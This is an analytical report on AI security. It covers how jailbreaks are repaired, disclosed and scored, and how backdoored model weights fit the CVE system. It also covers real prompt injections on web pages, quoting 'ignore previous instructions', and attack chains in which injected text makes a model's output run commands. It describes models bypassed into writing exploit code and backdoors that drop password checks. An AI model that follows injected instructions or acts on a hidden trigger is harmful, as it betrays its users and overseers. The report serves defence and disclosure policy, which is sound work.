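A trained model has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developers can retrain it, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), or add a filter that checks its inputs and outputs. These repairs usually make an attack succeed less often, but a reworded version may still work, and the repair may change how the model handles harmless requests.

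Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An attack succeeds in 20% of tries before a repair and in 2% afterwards. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds after the repair is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Before the repair, 10 tries gave about the same chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%), so the repair made the attack about ten times as much work. That helps a lot if each try costs money or risks exposure, but very little if a script can keep trying for free. If the supplier closed an account after five attempts, each account would give the attacker only about a 10% chance.

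The same arithmetic makes the repair hard to test. If an attack still works 3% of the time on the repaired model, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 1 in 20 chance of never seeing it succeed (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). These trials also test only the attack as originally written.

Anthropic repaired a flaw in its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

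Suppliers have made jailbreaks much harder to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Every system tested was still jailbroken eventually. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none did as well under attack as in ordinary safety tests.

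The gains may not last once attackers find a better method. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. In February the UK institute developed a stronger method that needs only the model's replies. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

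Suppliers also differ enormously. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known techniques against each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity. The results are in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026):

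| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A zero in this table means only that these attacks failed. Days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the paper is very unlikely to have been an attempt to discredit FAR.AI's test.

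Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how expensive the remaining attacks must be, and FAR.AI's table suggests that suppliers have a good deal of control over this expense.

### Naming the version and reproducing the flaw

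A report about a flaw in Ollama can identify the exact code by its version number, such as 0.17.0. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several model families and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.

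The person reporting a flaw often doesn't know which version of the model had it. Cattell and colleagues point out that users usually can't see the version of a hosted model, and that suppliers may retrain it continuously. Including a date and time in the report would help, as it would have in the EchoLeak record, because the supplier can look up what was running then.

Reproducing the flaw is harder too. A script that crashes TensorFlow will normally crash it again, while a prompt may work only some of the time. People also expect a model to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for an update to the training data, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable.

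A useful report should include how many times the reporter tried to trigger the flaw and how many tries worked. Cattell and colleagues warn that a supplier can still reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. Once the supplier has changed a hosted model, nobody outside can reproduce the flaw, so the dispute may never be settled. Flaws in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are easier to reproduce because a researcher can keep the exact file.

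### Embargoes without an end

Coordinated disclosure depends on a flaw being safe to publish after an agreed period, and jailbreaks often are not. If a small change to the jailbreak prompt gets past the repair, or if the prompt also works on another company's model, publishing it in full could help attackers long after the first supplier has responded.

Some suppliers require researchers to stay silent indefinitely about the flaws they find. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and similar weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved flaws unless the company consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. That seems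 a fair compromise, since the public mainly needs to know that a safeguard failed and how long the repair took.

Anthropic already runs a more open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can take part without an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing, and report the same flaw to other suppliers.

Researchers who find jailbreaks in other developers' models may have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

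The wider industry is no better prepared. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting any vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Those that did were fairly willing to hear about attacks that resemble ordinary security problems:

| Type of flaw | How often it was in scope |
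|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

Reports of both kinds of flaw from March 2020 would thus have a good chance of being accepted today. But Piao and colleagues also found that most of the harm in 1,130 reported AI incidents involved unsafe content, and companies accept reports about that less often.

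### What counts as a fixed version

When the supplier repairs a hosted model, every customer gets the repair without installing anything, but customers can't check what changed. Those who build products on a model may instead have to move to a newer one, which isn't always safer. The Hacker News' *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025) covers a test in which the security company SplxAI found OpenAI's GPT-4.1 three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse under the same standing instructions.

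"Fixed in version 2" would therefore be misleading for most model flaws. A record could instead give the date of the repair, the attack's measured success rate before and after it, the number of attempts, and whether the testers also tried variants. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 gives a rate for the reported technique, but omits the number of attempts used to calculate the 99% and how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks.

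### Other suppliers' models and downloaded copies

A bug in one company's code normally affects that company's product and anything that includes it, but a jailbreak can work on models whose developers share no code. In April 2025, CERT/CC warned of two jailbreak methods that worked on services from seven suppliers, according to The Hacker News. Nobody could have identified those services from a dependency list. Many attacks don't transfer between models, as the zeros in FAR.AI's table show, so somebody has to test each model.

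At present, the person who finds a flaw has to notify each affected organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement for its members to share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking it to publish how much they share.

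The developer of an open-weight model can release a repaired version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Old copies of LMCache also stay in use, but their owners are the potential victims, so they have good reason to update. The same is true of a company whose open-weight assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection. With a jailbreak, however, the person running the model may be the attacker, who will keep the old file and can remove any filter that came with it. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

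An embargo that lasts until everyone has updated does little to prevent misuse of open weights, so the useful time to find a flaw is before release.

### From CVE IDs for models to flaw reports

Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote CERT/CC's note, also led a 2020 paper that considered what would happen if flaws in ML algorithms and models received CVE IDs. Spring and colleagues thought the IDs might at least connect the academics who knew about these flaws with the people who ran the affected systems. But such an ID would make a poor alert, as would a single CVE ID covering all prompt injection. This problem is already visible in VU#425163.

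Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Each supplier would state that intent and scope in an extended model card, the document that describes what a model is for. An automated process would help reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

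Suppliers could write the scope so narrowly that nothing counts as a flaw, much as Anyscale's security model excluded Ray's missing login. To counter this, the proposal widens the scope when people commonly use a model for something its card leaves out. Cattell and colleagues raise another problem, which the proposal addresses less well. A report that a model is biased may rest on a biased sample, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

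A 2024 workshop led to a broader proposal, which Longpre and others published in 2025. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants asked for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better infrastructure for sharing reports. Myers, writing for Stanford's AI institute, reported plans for a prototype website and discussions about a coordination centre.

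The website now exists as FLARE-AI. A reporter answers six to about 30 questions, and the site produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter then chooses who should get the file. The site rejects reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs people to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy, which is nearly the same wording as the second part of the CVE definition. The CVE rules require this to be a security policy, but Longpre and colleagues also include policies on safety or other undesirable effects. A jailbreak that produces forbidden insults would therefore count as a flaw under their definition, although it would probably not get a CVE ID.

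FLARE-AI reports can also enter the existing system through CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University explains that specialists there look for the same flaw in other suppliers' products and can issue CVE IDs and public notes. Longpre and colleagues cite CERT/CC's 2024 account of its own work as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI flaws, but add that the AI field makes little use of these coordinators.

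When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues tried it out with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum were already struggling to check the reports they received, and FLARE-AI could add to that work, because a dozen teams would have to check a report sent to a dozen companies. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could avoid much of that duplication by checking the report first.

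Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would grade each report, tell all affected suppliers at once, set a time limit and publish statistics on repairs. CNAS proposes giving a similar job to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency.

Suppliers have some reasons to resist. A written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. Google has also argued that disclosure programmes are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their view for single techniques, while the UK institute's repeated successes support Google's view of the underlying weakness. Even so, a supplier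 needs a way to receive those few examples before it can use them.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The Fable 5 affair also showed the need for a common scale of severity. The US government considered the jailbreak serious enough to justify export controls, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from 0 to 4. The score adds up ratings of how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that takes attackers no further than their existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other ratings. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it.

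The first question makes the score depend on the date. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java library that became public in December 2021. Just before the flaw became public, the jailbreak would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A CVSS base score, by contrast, doesn't fall when other attack tools improve.

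If the tools attackers already have include other companies' jailbroken models, one company's weak safeguards lower the score of a similar jailbreak in another company's model. Two equally capable models with equally poor safeguards could each make the other's jailbreaks look harmless. The scale would be safer if raters compared a jailbreak only with what attackers can do without jailbreaking another model.

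0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* sets out an older formula from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × suppliers + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of tested suppliers, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works. The last is the average quality of the answers it gets. In the example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 suppliers, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%, and scores 6.95.

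This formula rewards transfer, which CVSS ignores, but it has no term for how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works perfectly on one model and can't be adapted to other subjects would score

10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) = 3.65

whether it produced a rude poem or a working weapon design. That may be acceptable for deciding what to pay a researcher, but it wouldn't have helped the government and Anthropic settle their argument.

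In November the Frontier Model Forum published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum's four ratings run from 0 to 3, and capability gain again matters most. In June, CNAS had proposed four rather different questions, including whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or through a long task that the model carries out by itself. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, is developing AIVSS, a score for AI vulnerabilities in general.

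| Scale | What it rates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's formula | Jailbreaks on any subject | In use for its bug bounty |
| Anthropic's CJS | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | Early draft, July 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum's framework | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | Version 1.0, open to comment until 21 December 2026 and not yet meant for use |
| CNAS's four questions | Jailbreaks on any subject | Proposal |
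| OWASP's AIVSS | AI vulnerabilities in general | Version 0.8 in mid-2026 |

Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, is cautiously optimistic about these scales but warns that they could repeat the mistakes of CVSS. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a serious threat in an agent that controls a company's servers, but a score for the technique alone can't reflect that difference. Organisations would have to adjust the score for their own systems, which most never did with CVSS.

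The other main objection is about who does the scoring. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* raises concerns about one company drafting standards for its whole industry, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that suppliers who boast of surviving outside tests have a reason to play down a failure. The CVE system has a similar weakness, since suppliers often score the flaws in their own products. But anyone can download an open-source package and challenge the score given to a flaw in it, while few outsiders can examine a hosted model's safeguards. An outside panel should at least be able to review the highest and most disputed ratings.

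### Backdoored weights and CVE IDs

A backdoor is the strongest candidate for a CVE ID among the problems inside a model, because someone put it there on purpose and it belongs to particular weights that a CVE record can list. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a coding model might write sound programs but leave out the password check when a file mentions a certain company.

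A backdoored model also fits the norms of vulnerability reporting better than a jailbreak does. The affected version is a file with a known hash, so a scanner can search a company's disks for it. A researcher who has the trigger can probably reproduce the behaviour reliably. If the developers still have clean weights from before the attack, they can offer those as the fixed version.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) says that the CVE Program has historically excluded backdoored models and poisoned datasets because it tracks vulnerabilities, not malicious components. The company, which sells security products, wants this changed. It gives no example of a rejected request, so it is hard to tell how often the exclusion has mattered.

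Under the current rules, whether a backdoored model gets a CVE ID should depend on how the backdoor got there. If an attacker replaces the weights in a well-known developer's official release, the case closely resembles the poisoned version of Trivy, which got a CVE ID because attackers had altered a legitimate product. If the attacker uploads a new model under their own name, it is closer to ordinary malware, and a record like OSV's "MAL" entries would suit it better.

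The harder case is a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data and publishes the resulting model. Nobody altered the release, but customers got a product with a hidden behaviour that its supplier never intended. A CVE ID seems justified here too. NVIDIA generally opposes CVE IDs for models, but its main exception is for deliberately poisoned training data. The CVE rules would be clearer if they mentioned this case.

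Finding a backdoor in a model is much harder than assigning it a CVE ID. A tester who does not know the trigger may see only a model that works well. Restoring clean weights is safer than fine-tuning, because nobody can confirm that fine-tuning has removed the behaviour unless they know every trigger.

A hash identifies only one exact file. People fine-tune open-weight models and use tools such as Ollama to quantize them into smaller formats. Each new file has a different hash, and some may keep the backdoor. A CVE record for backdoored weights would therefore need to list known derivatives as well as the original, and companies would need to track which model each of theirs came from.

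## How attacks on the software compare with attacks on the model

Most of the cases so far concern ordinary code, and a few what a model has learned. The table compares the main ones. "None known" means only that nobody has publicly reported an attack.

| Case and layer | Flaw | What the attacker needs | Known attacks | What attackers took | When the CVE ID came | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
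| TensorFlow (framework) | Missing size checks | Usually, to be running code there already | None known | Nothing known | Varied across more than 430 IDs | Add each check |
| PyTorch restricted mode (file loader) | A protection that failed | A victim who loads the file | None known | Nothing known | 11 weeks after the fix | New version |
| ShadowMQ (inference servers) | Unpickling any message | Access to the port | None known | Nothing known | Same day for LMCache, never for Sarathi-Serve | Replace pickle or check the sender, project by project |
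| Ray (cluster framework) | No login | Access to the dashboard | Two campaigns | Computing power, passwords | About 3 months after the report | Firewall, then a login by default |
| Ollama (inference server) | Missing size check | Access to the server | None known | Nothing known | 65 days after the fix | New version |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 (application builder) | Running visitors' code | One web request | On decoys within 20 hours | Keys and settings from decoys | Within 8 days of the advisory | New version |
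| LiteLLM connection test (gateway) | Running any command | A user's key, or none with the Starlette flaw | By June 2026 | Computing power | Within 10 days of publication | New version |
| Trivy and LiteLLM releases (packages) | Attackers' code in official releases | Stolen publishing credentials | March 2026 | Passwords and keys | 4 days after the Trivy attack | Remove the release, replace every exposed key |
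| EchoLeak (application and model) | Prompt injection and weak filters | An email to an employee | None known | Nothing known | About 5 months after the report | Close the way out |
| Proofpoint (model) | Scores that let outsiders copy a classifier | Many scored emails | None known | Nothing known | About 6 months after the last affected date | Reveal less |
| Fable 5 jailbreak (model) | Safeguards that a prompt can bypass | Access to the model | Researchers only | Nothing known | Never | A classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts |

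The confirmed break-ins at real organisations all came through software. The attackers mostly wanted passwords, keys and computing power, which they could have taken from any server. MITRE ATT&CK lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors that ShadowRay hit, and this mix suggests the attackers attacked whatever exposed systems they found. None of these cases includes a confirmed theft of a model's weights, perhaps because a stolen key is easier to use or sell than weights are.

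Attackers have favoured flaws that need only a web request and no help from a victim. The inference servers' ZeroMQ sockets are an exception, because no attacks on them are known even though a single message is enough. The sockets may be harder to find, or nobody may be monitoring them for attacks. Ollama is another exception, and an operator could easily overlook an attack on it because the three requests involved look like normal use.

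The wait for a CVE ID depended more on who requested it and whom they asked than on how dangerous the flaw was, which made little difference.

The type of repair corresponds more closely to whether the attack was on the software or the model. A new version removed Ollama's flaw for everyone who installed it, while the Fable 5 classifier only made one technique much less likely to work. Two software cases are exceptions. Ray had no fixed version for years, so its users had to rely on firewalls, and most of the work after the poisoned releases was replacing keys.

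### Three counts of public records

Three studies have counted AI flaws in public records, and all found more conventional software flaws than attacks through a model. However, their criteria for separating the two differ widely.

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One agent proposed a category and another criticised the choice. The system placed 1.05% of the records (roughly 1,340) in the AI supply chain, meaning traditional flaws in AI software, and 0.52% (roughly 670) under adversarial AI, meaning attacks on models.

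Both totals are fragile. TensorFlow alone had about 390 CVE records in those years. If they all went into the supply chain group, they would make up 29% of it, and one project's former habit of numbering almost every crash would explain much of the result. Small sorting errors could also inflate the adversarial group. If the agents wrongly placed just 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records there, that would produce

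126,000 × 0.005 = 630

false entries, nearly as many as the whole group contains.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used keywords such as "ollama" and "mcp" to find 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common flaw types were code injection (24), unsafe deserialization (22) and command injection (22). About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. They found no evidence of new kinds of coding mistake, but whoever writes an advisory chooses the flaw type from an existing list, which makes that result more likely.

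They then read a random sample of 100 advisories and labelled each by how an attacker would use the flaw. The labels were ten risk categories for language model applications from OWASP, the software security nonprofit, and an advisory could have several. Supply chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency (a model with more power to act than it should have) in 20, and prompt injection in 18. GitHub's format has no field for whether a model is involved, so a search of the records alone would not have produced these counts.

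Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asking whether the attack has to pass through a language model. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 records for 230 open-source AI components and found 41 that met this test, of which 21 (51.2%) were critical.

This high share is less surprising given that in 20 of the 41, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written. A flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server usually gets a high score, whoever wrote the code. Ma and colleagues also left out doubtful cases, and even if the 41 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%. The paper's abstract puts the critical share 15.5 percentage points above that of other flaws in AI software, but its analysis puts the gap at 28.8 points.

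Attacks involving the model make up a third of the AI-related records in Maugeri's count, 18% of Shifat and colleagues' sample, and 1.4% of the records that Ma and colleagues reviewed. The three studies used different records, but much of the difference must come from how they defined these attacks. For example, a flaw can involve a prompt without needing one, and its description can mention a model that plays no part in the attack.

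### Why the counts cannot settle the question

These shares don't show which kind of attack is the greater threat. The CVE rules leave out most model behaviour, so a thousand jailbreaks may produce no CVE records, while crashes in TensorFlow produced hundreds. Some flaws may also never reach a supplier, since over a third of the companies that Piao and colleagues examined had no channel for reporting them.

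Evidence of exploitation is also skewed toward attacks on the software. A cryptocurrency miner leaves a running process, a large bill and a connection to a mining pool. An assistant that leaks a file after reading an email is harder to notice because reading and writing text is its normal activity. The KEV catalog can't correct for this because it lists only flaws with CVE IDs.

Counts of exploited AI software are not very reliable either. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* reports exploit evidence for 4.2% of the more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs the security company tracks. That is three times the share of all records that VulnCheck considers exploited, but Expel also counts demonstration code and EPSS scores as evidence. Nine of the ten tools it profiles have exactly three CVEs with exploit evidence, which suggests that Expel listed three per tool rather than counting them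 all.

Expel checked whether vulnerability scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 could detect the riskiest flaws in each AI tool. Coverage was complete for Langflow and Ollama, but only 33% for Flowise, a visual tool for building AI applications, and 22% for Hugging Face's software. Scanners may therefore miss a flaw even if it has a CVE ID.

### Case studies and decoy servers

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, doesn't depend on CVE IDs. It contained 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives a later total of 68. The rise partly reflects the effort put into collecting them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 20 new case studies to a project with 16 companies.

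The ATLAS case studies mix real incidents with researchers' demonstrations, so their number is a poor measure of real attacks. ATLAS now grades each technique by its evidence, which is more informative for defenders than the number of case studies. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack.

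GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers (honeypots) between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns it describes tried to make the servers connect to the attackers' machines, partly through Ollama's function for downloading models.

Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a separate set of honeypots, run by Pillar Security, which recorded 35,000 sessions, an average of 972 a day. The attackers looked for open AI services, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes tens of thousands of requests between February and June 2026 that exploited no flaw. The senders were checking whether a server was running and which models it offered.

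Much of this activity is neither a software exploit nor a model-level attack. When an owner leaves an Ollama server open, an intruder can use it without exploiting a bug or tricking the model, and no CVE record will cover the exposure. Honeypot data also overrepresents attacks on servers, because a decoy Ollama server can't record an attack on an assistant that reads a company's mail.

### Prompt injection on real websites

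The best public evidence of model-level attacks outside laboratories comes from searches of the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices, then reviewed all 31,206 matches to remove tutorials and news articles. This left 15,387 real injections. Those from the web crawl were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000.

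Most of these instructions were hardly attacks. In the main crawl, the sites' own operators had written about 81% of them. The most common one was for the AI system to return random numbers. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation.

The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify where an instruction comes from, such as a hidden comment.

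Google searched the same public web archive and reported in April 2026 that the injections it found were mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few aimed to steal data or delete the reader's files, but they were crude, and Google saw little use of the better methods that researchers had published. Detections of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the rise may be from a very small number.

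Some injections are clearly intended for crime. On a page selling fake military glasses, Unit 42 found 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. It knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertising checker in real use. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes other injections on live sites, aimed at financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys.

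These searches are better at finding clumsy attacks than careful ones. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both started by searching for known phrases, which the EchoLeak email avoided by imitating ordinary office email. A web crawl also misses private mailboxes, where a successful injection could do the most damage. The studies show that people are trying prompt injection, but they can't show how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

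### From guessing at filters to instructing assistants

Before most companies used language models, researchers were already asking whether real attackers targeted machine learning models. Academics usually create adversarial examples by computing gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the model's answer. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents for real uses of this method and found none.

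They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked more closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort and money, and that researchers measure both badly. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the attack with more queries may have taken less of people's time. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 research papers on attacking or defending models, only three gave any cost in dollars.

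*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, likewise concluded that security incidents involving models were less common than ordinary ones. Apruzzese and colleagues qualified the claim in their title, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their narrow claim has held up in at least one field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see inside the model or easily query it.

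Attackers no longer need gradients to manipulate many models. A language model accepts instructions in plain words, so the guessing that worked on phishing detectors in 2022 can work on an assistant too. Attackers also gain more when they succeed, because fooling an assistant may let them open a mailbox or run a command, whereas fooling a phishing detector got one page past a filter. Google expects more injection attacks partly for this reason.

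### Cost, reliability and harm

An exploit for a software flaw takes almost no effort to reuse. The Langflow attack takes one request and works on any unpatched server the attacker can reach. A prompt injection is easy to write, but the attacker has to adapt it to the product's filters and find a way to get the data out, and may have to start again when the supplier closes that route. The effort a jailbreak takes depends heavily on the supplier, as FAR.AI's tests showed.

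Software exploits are also more reliable. A server without a login accepts the attacker's job nearly every time, while a model may not follow an injected instruction. But low reliability matters less when many systems process the same text. If an injection works 1% of the time and 10,000 assistants process the page, about 100 will follow the instruction. That may be enough for a fraudster, but a 1% success rate is of little use to someone targeting one company. A well-designed injection such as EchoLeak's is probably far more reliable than the average one on the web.

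The two kinds of attack reach different victims. A firewall would have protected most Ray clusters, but EchoLeak used email, which firewalls are meant to let through, so it could have reached companies that exposed nothing to the internet. But Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer at once, while old copies of Ollama stay vulnerable until their owners update them.

Attacks on the software and attacks on the model can both be hard to detect, but an operator can do more to find software attacks. They can search their own machines and logs for a cryptocurrency miner or an unfamiliar job. An attack on a hosted assistant may leave traces only on the supplier's servers, as ShadowLeak did.

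Attackers who can run code on a server get access to everything the server can access. Prompt injection lets them do only what the application allows the model to do, which may be almost nothing for a chatbot and a great deal for an agent with access to a company's systems. So far, attacks on software have done much more confirmed harm to organisations that run ML systems than attacks on models have. That comparison leaves out most jailbreaks, because they usually harm someone outside the organisation, such as the target of a cyberattack that the model helped to plan.

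### When injected text reaches a code flaw

The strongest attacks can combine an attack on the model with one on the software. Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-46725 in Langroid, a framework for building AI agents. One of its agents answers questions by having the model write a short expression, such as one that calculates an average. Pandas, a Python data library, then evaluates the expression. An attacker who could influence the model's input could get the model to write a harmful expression instead, and pandas might then run commands on the machine.

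This attack combines a prompt injection with an old kind of coding mistake, evaluating text from an untrusted source without checking it. The programmer may have trusted the expression because it came from the company's own model, but a model that reads a stranger's text can pass along the stranger's instructions.

Shifat and colleagues found similar chains, in which a prompt changes what the model sends to a tool and the tool runs it as a command. Seven of the 100 advisories they studied combined prompt injection, unsafe handling of the model's output and excessive agency. The CWE label on such an advisory usually names only the last step, such as command injection. A company reading the record could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe because outsiders can't reach the tool directly.

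It is better to make repairs in the code than in the model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that developers can't solve prompt injection once and move on. But they can restrict what a tool accepts, for instance to a short list of calculations, and then test that it rejects everything else. The software then won't run a harmful expression even if the model writes one.

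Writing that restriction is harder than adding a missing size check, because the feature exists to let the model write expressions. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI repair tool and model on flaws of this kind. On average, 72.3% of the patches either passed the security tests but broke the feature, or kept the feature working but failed the security tests.

AI agents have also exploited ordinary software flaws themselves, in which case the model is the attacker and not the target.

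An attack on the software can also make it easier to attack the model. Attackers could have used the Hugging Face tokens on compromised Ray clusters to publish backdoored models. A break-in at an inference server could expose the model's weights, which would let an attacker compute gradients on their own machine. None of the attacks described here is known to have led to an attack on a model. But a company that worries about adversarial examples should secure its inference server first, because stolen weights would remove one of the main obstacles to creating them.
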